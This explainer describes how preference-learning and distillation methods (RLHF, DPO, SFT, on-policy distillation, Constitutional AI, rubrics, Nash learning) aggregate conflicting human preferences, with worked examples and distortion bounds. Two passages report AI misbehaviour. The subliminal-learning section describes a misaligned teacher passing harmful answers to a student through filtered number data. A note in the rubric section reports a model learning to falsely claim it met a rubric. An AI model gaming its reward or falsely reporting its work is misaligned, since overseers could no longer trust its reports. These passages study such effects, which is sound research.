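*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from judgements of single responses, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down, rather than from comparisons. This lets developers use feedback from ordinary users, who rarely see two answers side by side. According to *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), KTO maximises a measure of value taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

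Approvals of single answers introduce a new ambiguity, because people have different standards for approval. With the same rankings, the five annotators can produce data that favour different answers. If each approves only their favourite, B gets the most approvals, with three to A's two and C's none. If each approves their top two, A gets the most, with five to B's three and C's two.

### What DPO favours when people disagree

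In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied DPO when several types of people have different rewards. They extended the Borda theorem for reward models to DPO, showing that with enough data, a response's gain in probability relative to the reference policy follows its Borda count.

Shirali and colleagues compare this with a policy that maximises the average reward across people. They chose the average partly because comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards would not change any of that person's choices, but it could change the winner under a rule such as "maximise the reward of whoever is worst off". Only averages, weighted or unweighted, avoid this problem. But an average assumes that a point of reward means the same for everyone, and they accept that the choice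 of rule is a social question as well as a technical one.

#### Summaries that nobody strongly wants

In their example, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. When people compare medium with long, the second and third groups each choose medium 73% of the time, and the first group chooses it 5% of the time. Medium wins 50.3% of these comparisons, and the same share against short. How strongly the first group prefers long has little effect on the result, because even someone with a very strong preference can choose long at most 100% of the time.

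Although two groups have strong feelings about length, DPO produces almost a tie, with medium slightly ahead. Starting from equal probabilities, at β = 0.1, a model trained with DPO would produce medium summaries about 36% of the time and the other two lengths 32% each. The policy that maximises average reward under the same penalty would produce medium summaries only 2% of the time.

A similar effect can override a minority. Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer one response to another (a reward of 1 against 0.5), but the other 10% find the first response offensive and give it −10. The first response wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, although its average reward is lower.

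#### How sampling changes the winner

DPO follows the Borda count, so it is as sensitive as a reward model to which responses annotators see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses, P, Q and R. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. Q has the highest average reward, at 5, followed by P at 4.5 and R at 4. P and Q appear equally often in the data, and R is rare.

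| R's share of sampled responses | P's average win rate | Q's average win rate | DPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.05% | 50.14% | Q |
| 0.04 | 50.20% | 50.18% | P |

Q narrowly beats P when people compare the two directly. But P beats R 57% of the time and Q beats R only 52% of the time, so P benefits more when R appears more often. No one's opinion has changed, and collecting more data with the same shares would not correct the result. Because the margins are tiny, DPO would give P and Q similar probabilities near the tipping point, but a small β would magnify the difference as the shares moved further from that point.

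The winner can also depend on η, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their own rewards. If annotators see all three responses equally often, DPO favours P at η = 1 and Q at η = 0.5.

To see whether real opinions are this sensitive, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling shares. Changing the shares could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle and offered four answers. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, but the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. The researchers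 inferred these rewards from survey answers and did not train a model on them.

### Corrections and the information they need

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average reward, however many are collected. In the case of the offensive response, the 56% vote could come from a population where 90% mildly prefer it and 10% strongly object, or from one where everyone has the same slight preference for it. The records would look identical, but a different response would have the higher average reward in each case.

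#### Linking two labels from the same person

One partial remedy needs only a record of which labels came from the same annotator. DPO effectively predicts votes from the average difference in reward, as if everyone were average. Shirali and colleagues add a correction for how much people vary:

P(y beats y′) ≈ σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V.

Here h is the difference between the two implicit rewards, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, V is the variance of the reward difference across people, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

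The developer can use the linked labels to estimate V. If everyone has the same rewards, knowing one of a person's choices doesn't improve a prediction of their next one. If people differ, someone who has just chosen a long summary is more likely to choose a long one again. A separate model learns these patterns from pairs of labels, and the developer doesn't need to know anything else about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues proved that standard estimation methods can't recover V from anonymous labels.

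They tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups. Ordinary DPO favoured responses between the two peaks in average reward. With α = 1, the value the theory suggests, the corrected version already favoured the peaks, and larger values strengthened the effect. The correction is an approximation, so it does not guarantee the right policy.

#### Asking every type about every pair

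A developer can aim for the exact answer with much more information, such as judgments of every pair from one person of each type. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all types agree and train on those with a modified DPO loss, which multiplies h by the number of types.

Discarding every disagreement can help a model respect different preferences because the method assumes that people's choices are partly random, so even types with opposed tastes sometimes agree by chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone agrees on y rather than y′ depend on the *sum* of their reward differences. A type with a strong preference rarely chooses the other answer, so the strength of its preference affects these odds. If choices were not random at all, as in the five-annotator example, the method would keep only the comparison between A and C and learn nothing about careful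 and blunt answers.

Shirali and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with new labels from three simulated types who cared only about length. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4%. The same change raised a separate reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%, so even the ordinary reward model was far more accurate than the improved DPO. Consensus was also easy to reach in this experiment, because the researchers could keep drawing simulated labels for a pair until all three types agreed. With real annotators, each attempt would cost money, and a strongly contested pair might need many attempts.

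They then proved that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods. With more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss that is sure to find the policy with the highest average reward, given enough data, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that, like DPO's, use the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. A developer who trains directly on comparisons with such a loss therefore can't both have that guarantee and learn from disagreements.

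Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running ordinary DPO. This uses all the data and still avoids reinforcement learning, but it brings back the reward models that DPO was meant to remove, and the developer must know each annotator's type.

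## Learning by copying: supervised fine-tuning, distillation and AI feedback

RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons, and both favour A, the careful answer, when trained on the five annotators' comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns from example answers. If the annotators hold the same opinions but each writes a favourite answer, training on those answers produces a model that usually gives B, the blunt answer.

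### The supervised fine-tuning loss

For a demonstration y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Each term is small when the model gives the demonstration's next token a high probability. Lambert explains that, unlike in pre-training, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions.

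The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole demonstration. If p(y) is the share of demonstrations that give answer y, the average loss is therefore

−Σ p(y) · log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

H(p) is the *entropy* of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero only when π equals p, so the best policy reproduces the mix of demonstrations.

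Two annotators wrote A and three wrote B, so the best policy gives A 40%, B 60% and C nothing. The average loss falls from 1.10 under the reference policy to 0.67. A model that gave B 90% and A 10% would have a loss of 0.98, because it gives too little probability to the answer two people wrote. The optimum doesn't depend on the reference policy, whereas in RLHF and DPO it does, although in practice the starting point still influences what a model learns from limited data.

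SFT uses only each person's first choice. The demonstrations therefore don't show that nobody ranks A last, which helped put A ahead in the Borda count.

### Random dictatorship

Suppose the group picked one of the five annotators at random and gave everyone that person's favourite answer. The result would be A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5, the same probabilities as sampling from the fine-tuned model. Social choice theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*.

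Under the Borda count, two of B's supporters could make B win by falsely ranking C above A. Under random dictatorship, a person's report matters only when the draw picks that person, so the best report is always their true favourite. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this holds for models too, if people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. They also prove that random dictatorship respects unanimous preferences. In 1977, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that no other rule has both properties when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way.

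Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. If 95 out of 100 people slightly prefer an answer that badly harms the other five, that answer is chosen 95% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that total welfare can be lower than the best possible by an arbitrarily large factor. In four real datasets, on subjects such as kidney allocation and responses from language models, they found only limited losses, because preferences there did not have this extreme pattern.

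They also derive a link to RLHF, but it holds only for totals across questions. For the five annotators, the Bradley–Terry model picks A over B 58% of the time, while a randomly drawn annotator would do so 40% of the time. Each response still wins the same total number of contests either way, and in their model that total determines everyone's welfare. The link no longer holds once reinforcement learning with a small β magnifies the gaps between scores.

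### When the likeness fails

A fine-tuned model behaves like a random dictatorship only if it samples its answers. A system that always returned the most likely answer would act like a *plurality vote*, in which the option with the most first choices wins. B's share of the answers would rise from 60% to 100%, and the two people who want a careful answer would never get one.

Real models pick one token at a time rather than a whole answer, so wording can change which answer they give. Suppose the three blunt writers begin with "Take", "Yes" and "Accept", while both careful writers begin with "There". The most likely first token is "There", at 40% against 20% for each of the others. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write the careful answer, even though most of the writers were blunt. Sampling avoids this problem, since the three blunt openings still add up to 60%.

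The draw may also be uneven. Each person has influence in proportion to the number of demonstrations they contribute. The way a program averages the loss can also matter. If it averages within each demonstration first, each token of a short answer counts for more than each token of a long one. If A has 200 tokens, B has 50, and their wording differs from the start, the best policy would produce B 86% of the time.

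Most prompts in real datasets have a single demonstration, so the developer in effect selects the dictator for each prompt by assigning it to an annotator. If the model learns the demonstrations imperfectly, it can start an answer in one annotator's style and finish in another's, which no single annotator would do.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that once training has settled, a model's average entropy on its training data exceeds the entropy of the data by exactly the remaining KL divergence. A model that cannot match its examples is therefore more varied than they are. It spreads probability onto text nobody wrote and does not become overconfident about the most common examples.

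The proof also implies that a model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for the OLMo 2 models after pre-training and after SFT. Fine-tuning still made those models' output less varied, because the fine-tuning examples were less varied than ordinary text. This may also be why Olmo 3's Think version lost so much diversity during SFT.

### Three ways to copy a teacher

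People now write few of the demonstrations. According to Lambert, datasets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT's release, but large sets of model-written examples now work better for most tasks. Training on model-written examples is called distillation, and it has three main forms.

**Copying text** is ordinary SFT on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives A 40% and B 60% and samples its answers, the student learns the same split. An influential 2016 method instead searched for one highly probable output per prompt. With this teacher, the search would find B, and A would never appear in the student's training data.

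**Matching probabilities** means training the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The first token's probabilities can show the full 40–60 split, whereas a sampled answer is only one draw from the teacher. This method usually requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

**On-policy distillation** has the teacher score the student's own writing:

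1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the response, which gives the probability the teacher would have assigned to each token.
3. The program gives each token a reward of log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the student with these token rewards.

If each answer is a single token and the student starts with a probability of one third for each, the rewards with the 40–60 teacher are 0.18 for A, 0.59 for B, and a very large negative value for C, which developers often cap. As B becomes more probable, its reward shrinks, reaching zero when the student matches the teacher.

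The main reason for training a student model on its own writing is that mistakes compound. A student trained only on its teacher's text has few examples of how to continue after its own errors. Lambert cites a proof from research on imitation learning that errors can grow with the square of a sequence's length when the learner just copies an expert, but only in proportion to the length when an expert corrects the learner's own attempts. The proof does not apply exactly to language models.

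Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities produced large penalties for the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not for the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole response one bad score.

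### A small student and a divided teacher

Training a student model to copy a teacher's text or match its probabilities usually minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), which mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which mainly penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher rarely would. Both have the same optimum if the student can copy the teacher perfectly.

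The direction matters when the student is too small for that. Suppose the teacher gives A 39%, B 59% and C 2%, and the student can learn only one of three policies.

| Student's policy (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 90%, 2%, 8% | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| 2%, 90%, 8% | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Forward KL is lowest for the even split, so the student gives the padded answer a third of the time, although all five annotators prefer A to it. Its outputs therefore give little indication of what people want. Reverse KL is lowest for the policy that nearly always gives B, so the careful answer almost disappears, which hides the annotators' disagreement.

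*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) demonstrates the second effect with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under reverse KL, the student concentrated on the larger peak and was more confident than the teacher.

Zucchet and Linderman found the same tendency in language models. They used mathematics problems to distill several Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever teacher they used. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text had much less effect, so developers who want on-policy distillation without losing variety could use forward KL. In a simplified model, however, reverse KL also raised entropy when the teacher was far too hard to copy.

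One reason to accept the narrower student is that it can score higher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons in mathematics in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average, though in one setting it also produced low entropy and much longer responses. Concentrating on one good method does little harm on a mathematics problem, but on a contested question it leaves out answers that some people hold.

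### On-policy results and several teachers

On-policy distillation spread quickly because it takes little compute. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

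Thinking Machines repeated the idea with a student that had already learned from 400,000 teacher-written examples and scored 60% on the same test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by copying more text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the teacher's text was already available. It extrapolated that estimate from a trend rather than completing the run. These comparisons also leave out the computation used to train the teacher, and they use problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence of how faithfully a student copies a teacher's views.

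Developers also use the method to merge specialist models into one, as they did for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained separate teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all from the same fine-tuned model. A student then answered prompts from all three subjects, and the teacher for each subject scored the answers. On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the level of the specialists, the student averaged 0.937, compared with 0.882 for reinforcement learning on all three subjects together. With Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the student equalled or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

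Most systems with several teachers choose among them by the prompt's subject label, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026). The student therefore learns each subject from only one teacher. If a developer labels the job offer question "general chat", the general chat teacher determines whether the student learns to answer it carefully or bluntly.

Developers can instead blend several teachers' probabilities on the same prompt, and the direction of the KL then works as an aggregation rule. With a weight wₖ for each teacher Tₖ, and a student that can learn any policy, the two optimal policies are

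forward: π(y) = Σ wₖ · Tₖ(y), and reverse: π(y) ∝ Π Tₖ(y)^wₖ.

The forward version takes a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, and the reverse version multiplies them. Suppose one teacher, with a weight of 0.4, represents the two annotators who like the careful answer, and another, with a weight of 0.6, represents the other three.

| | A (careful) | B (blunt) | C (padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
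| First teacher | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Second teacher | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Student, forward KL | 41% | 54% | 4% |
| Student, reverse KL | 57% | 37% | 6% |

The winner changes even though the teachers and their weights stay the same. Multiplication lets a teacher nearly rule out an answer by rarely giving it. The first teacher almost never gives B, while the second gives A fairly often, so A wins.

The weights given to the teachers also need a justification. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set them for each token according to how far each teacher has moved from a shared reference model. Specialists move further on their own subjects, so this distance is a reasonable sign of expertise in mathematics or code. On a contested question, it might only show which teacher had the most one-sided training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also warns that different teachers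 may provide incompatible supervision.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that don't appear to be in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

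The researchers then used a teacher that gave harmful answers because of earlier training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10% of unrelated questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably did not contain a hidden message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

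Ma and colleagues start their teachers and student from the same model because it keeps training stable. Subliminal learning also works best when the teacher and student share a starting model. A teacher model trained for mathematics could in principle pass on its leanings about other subjects through mathematics problems alone, and a developer who checked the text for opinions would find none.

### Constitutional AI

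A developer can use a model as a judge instead of copying its answers. This *AI feedback* is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

Anthropic introduced the best-known early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages:

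1. A model answered a prompt, criticised its own answer using a principle from the list, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the final versions.
2. A model compared pairs of responses using a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then used reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

At the time, Anthropic used this method for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

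The random draw in the second stage is a small random dictatorship of principles instead of people, and the reward model then combines the results much as it combines annotators' votes. Suppose a constitution has two principles that favour careful advice and three that favour directness. The judge ranks A, C, B under the first kind and B, A, C under the second. The Borda count gives A 70% and B 60%, as it did for the five annotators. Repeating a principle works like adding voters, so if the drafter adds two more principles that ask for directness in different words, B leads by 71% to 64%.

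Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Low noise can be misleading on a contested question. Five people might split three to two between A and B, but one AI judge asked five times may choose the same answer every time, and its labels would not show that people disagree. Research that Lambert cites found that models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

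### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many developers moved from general principles to *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the usual reward score is

score = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is a criterion's weight and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also subtract points for specific faults.

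For the job offer question, a rubric might have three criteria: the answer weighs both sides, gives a clear recommendation and contains no padding. Answer A meets the first and third criteria, B meets the second and third, and C meets only the first.

| Weights (both sides, recommendation, no padding) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 1, 3, 1 | 40% | 80% | 20% |

The first set of weights gives the same ranking as the two annotators who like careful advice, and the second gives the same ranking as the other three. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would make A about 55 times as likely as B under the first set, and B about 55 times as likely as A under the second. All three criteria sound sensible, and someone reading the rubric might never realise that the weights determine which annotators' ranking the model is trained to follow.

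That author is often another model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt, without any human preference labels or reference answers. A Qwen model judged each criterion as met, partly met or unmet and gave the response an overall mark, while small programs checked requirements such as length. Reinforcement learning on this combined score raised the average across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points for each of four models. The benchmarks cover instruction following and writing, and AI judges score some of them, so the gains are clearer evidence of better agreement with automated standards than with people's wishes.

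The choice of judge also affects the results. Weng and colleagues tested their scoring method on RewardBench 2, a collection of responses with known better and worse answers. The method scored 78.1% with one Qwen model as the judge and 85.1% with a newer one. On items about following precise instructions, the gap was 17 points. Judges can interpret even a fixed rubric differently, so "shows appropriate caution" could favour A with one judge and B with another.

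*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on a rubric without a judge. The researchers put the rubric in a model's prompt, which raised one model's score on medical questions from 33% to 78%. They then used the prompted model as the teacher for a copy that never saw the rubric. This student wrote the responses and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Across four models, the method raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for reinforcement learning with a judge, and avoided about a million judge calls. The researchers treat the two results as equal, and found that reinforcement learning with a stronger judge could sometimes do better than their method.

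The two approaches also work in sequence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first distilled a larger teacher that could see the rubric, then continued with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a student with seven billion parameters scored 0.673, against 0.582 with distillation alone and 0.583 with reinforcement learning alone. (When they replaced the first stage with ordinary SFT, the model sometimes learned to claim that it had met the rubric, a kind of gaming that a later section covers.)

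In all of these systems, disagreements are settled by both the written principles or rubric and the judge model's training. Whoever writes the text decides which considerations count and how much, and a developer can share that job with the public, as a later section describes. The judge's training then determines how it applies the text to a particular answer. Training has the same influence when a developer distills a teacher that was given the rubric, because the teacher must still interpret "appropriate caution", and it does so based on the preferences its own developer trained it on.

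## What is lost when comparisons stand in for welfare

A comparison records which of two responses a person prefers, but not how strongly. Two annotators who prefer a blunt answer to a careful one leave the same record, even if one finds the careful answer almost as good and the other finds it nearly useless. If people disagree and the developer wants the model to serve them well on average, the best response can depend on how strong their preferences are.

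Suppose each of the five annotators gives every response a value, or *utility*, between 0 and 1, and always chooses the response they value more. The two who like careful advice value A at 1, the padded answer C at 0.5 and the blunt answer B at 0. The other three value B at 1, C at 0 and A somewhere in between.

| Value the three place on A | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
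| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A is much better on average in the first case, and B is better in the second. But nobody's ranking changes, so all 15 comparisons are the same in both cases. RLHF and DPO therefore favour A both times, and repeating the comparisons would not help.

### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of this problem is *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

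If the two cases in the table were the only possibilities, a model that always gave A would have a distortion of 1.30 (0.60/0.46), and one that always gave B would have 1.57 (0.94/0.60). A model that gave A 61% of the time and B 39% would do better than either, at 1.17, because randomising limits the loss whichever case is real.

Distortion is much worse when people always choose the option they value more. Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count, the rule behind RLHF's scores, then has unbounded distortion.

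### Why inconsistent choices help

Real people are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency carries information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, choosing y over y′ with probability

σ( η · (u(y) − u(y′)) ),

where u is that person's utility and η is how sharply their choices follow it. (The paper writes β for η.) Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can differ between people in any way.

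At η = 5, someone who values B at 1 and A at 0.9 picks B 62% of the time, while someone who values B at 1 but A at 0.1 picks B 99% of the time. If the five annotators chose this way, A would beat B in 62% of comparisons in the first case and 40% in the second, so the response with the higher average value would win both times.

Comparisons cannot always stand in for welfare, because the logistic curve relating a gap in utility to the chance of picking the better response flattens out. Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises that chance only from 92% to 99%, so comparisons understate strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is therefore unavoidable when each person supplies one comparison, however many people take part.

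In their construction, a small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and everything else at some tiny amount. At η = 5, the minority might be 2.5% of people and the tiny amount 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, so the comparisons give no clue about which response is special, and with many responses a guess will almost always miss it. Its average utility is about 0.025, while the others average just under 0.01, which gives a distortion of about 2.5. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

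(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10, and stays very close to η/2 after that. As η rises, each choice shows more reliably which option a person prefers, but less reliably how strongly they prefer it.

A ratio can make a small loss look large. In the example above, the best response is 2.5 times as good as the others, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

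### How far RLHF and DPO fall short

Gölz and colleagues compared the main methods with this minimum, assuming unlimited data and a model that can learn any policy. They treated the KL penalty as a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and compared each method only with policies within the same limit. RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this setting.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
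|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | About η | Can grow exponentially with η |

The figure of "about η" for RLHF without a limit combines results from two papers. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound to twice the unavoidable minimum, and found the same bound for the Copeland rule, which a reward model follows when it learns from majority labels. Random dictatorship, the rule that supervised fine-tuning resembles, has far higher worst-case distortion, which grows in proportion to the number of responses.

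RLHF can go badly wrong under a KL limit because a response's score depends on which other responses annotators compared it with. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, and η is 10. Almost everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Z wins nearly all its comparisons, but because of that small minority, Y beats Z very slightly more often than X does. If Z appears in the data 30,000 times as often as X or Y, almost all the evidence about X and Y comes from their comparisons with Z, so Y gets a higher score than X.

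This would do no harm if the policy could produce Z. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps it that way. That leaves X and Y, and RLHF selects Y, with an average utility of 0.0002, over X, with an average of 0.1. The result is one five-hundredth of the average utility that was possible. Gölz and colleagues use the same construction in their proof. They also show that if the developer draws the two responses in each pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed η.

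### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos and colleagues introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces reward scores with a model that predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response, and the one people prefer wins. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself.

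For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium is a *maximal lottery*, a way of choosing a response at random that no other way beats on average in majority comparisons. For the five annotators, it gives B every time. B beats A and C by three votes to two, so a lottery that sometimes gave A or C would lose on average to one that always gave B. The same is true whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also consider three people whose preferences form a perfect cycle. There the maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time, whereas RLHF would probably settle on one by accident.

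A comparison with IPO, the variant of DPO that uses average win rates, shows where the difference comes from. With equal starting probabilities and the same penalty, the two methods lead to these policies:

| β | IPO (A, B, C) | Nash learning (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65%, 33%, 2% | 31%, 64%, 5% |
| 0.02 | 97%, 3%, almost 0 | 1%, 99%, 1% |

IPO measures win rates against the fixed responses in the data, a third of which are C. Nash learning measures them against the policy's own responses. As the policy stops producing C, A's wins over C stop counting, and the result depends on the comparison between A and B, which B wins.

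Adding exact copies of a response can't change a maximal lottery's outcome in the way it changes a Borda count, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can, no matter how similar they are to the original.

#### Why it reaches the minimum

The proof takes three steps:

1. No policy within the KL limit beats the Nash policy on average. That includes the policy with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with that one.
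2. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − ½ is at most η(Lu − ℓv). Here L is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is ¼, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η.
3. Averaging over people and responses gives 0 ≤ L · (Nash policy's average utility) − ℓ · (best average utility). The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the unavoidable minimum.

RLHF has no equivalent of the first step, because it never compares its chosen policy directly with the best one. The argument for Nash learning holds regardless of which responses the annotators saw or which reference policy was used.

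This guarantee concerns the worst case, and another method can do better in a particular case. If the three annotators value A at 0.9, Nash learning delivers an average of 0.60, while RLHF could deliver nearly 0.94. The theorem also guarantees nothing for those five people, because they always choose what they value more, which amounts to an infinite η.

### The reply in defence of RLHF

Gölz and colleagues did not settle what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy produces. In the X, Y and Z example, Z dominates the data, but the reference policy hardly ever produces it.

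B measures the mismatch between the two distributions by bounding the logarithm of their ratio. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is roughly η times B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The best guarantee a method can offer from comparisons is a loss by a factor of about η/2, so at η = 10 even an optimal method might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the matched result as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", which is too generous when η is large.

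The two papers are compatible. Together they show that RLHF can do much worse than other methods that learn from single comparisons when people's preferences differ and the data is badly matched, though differing preferences alone do not have this effect. Nash learning removes the danger from badly matched data, but not the loss that differing preferences cause on their own. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. Some common practices work against this, such as keeping only each prompt's best and worst responses, as for Apertus 1.5, or taking pairs from other models, as for Olmo 3.

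The size of the loss in a real project also depends on η, which is hard to estimate from anonymous comparisons because careless choices and real disagreement can produce the same records.

### Protecting the worst-off

All of these results take average utility as the goal. The average can be high even when the model serves some people badly. Under Nash learning, for example, the two annotators who like careful advice always get a response they value at 0. An alternative goal, *max–min*, is to make the worst-off person or group as well off as possible.

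For the five annotators, the max–min policy depends on what A is worth to the three.

| Value the three place on A | Highest average | Max–min policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always A: the two get 1, the three get 0.9 | A 91%, B 9%: everyone gets 0.91 |
| 0.1 | Always B: the two get 0, the three get 1 | A 53%, B 47%: everyone gets 0.53 |

The average falls modestly here, by 0.03 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. But max–min ignores group size. If 998 people, rather than three, liked blunt answers and each valued A at 0.1, the policy would stay the same and the average would fall from 0.998 to 0.53 to benefit two people.

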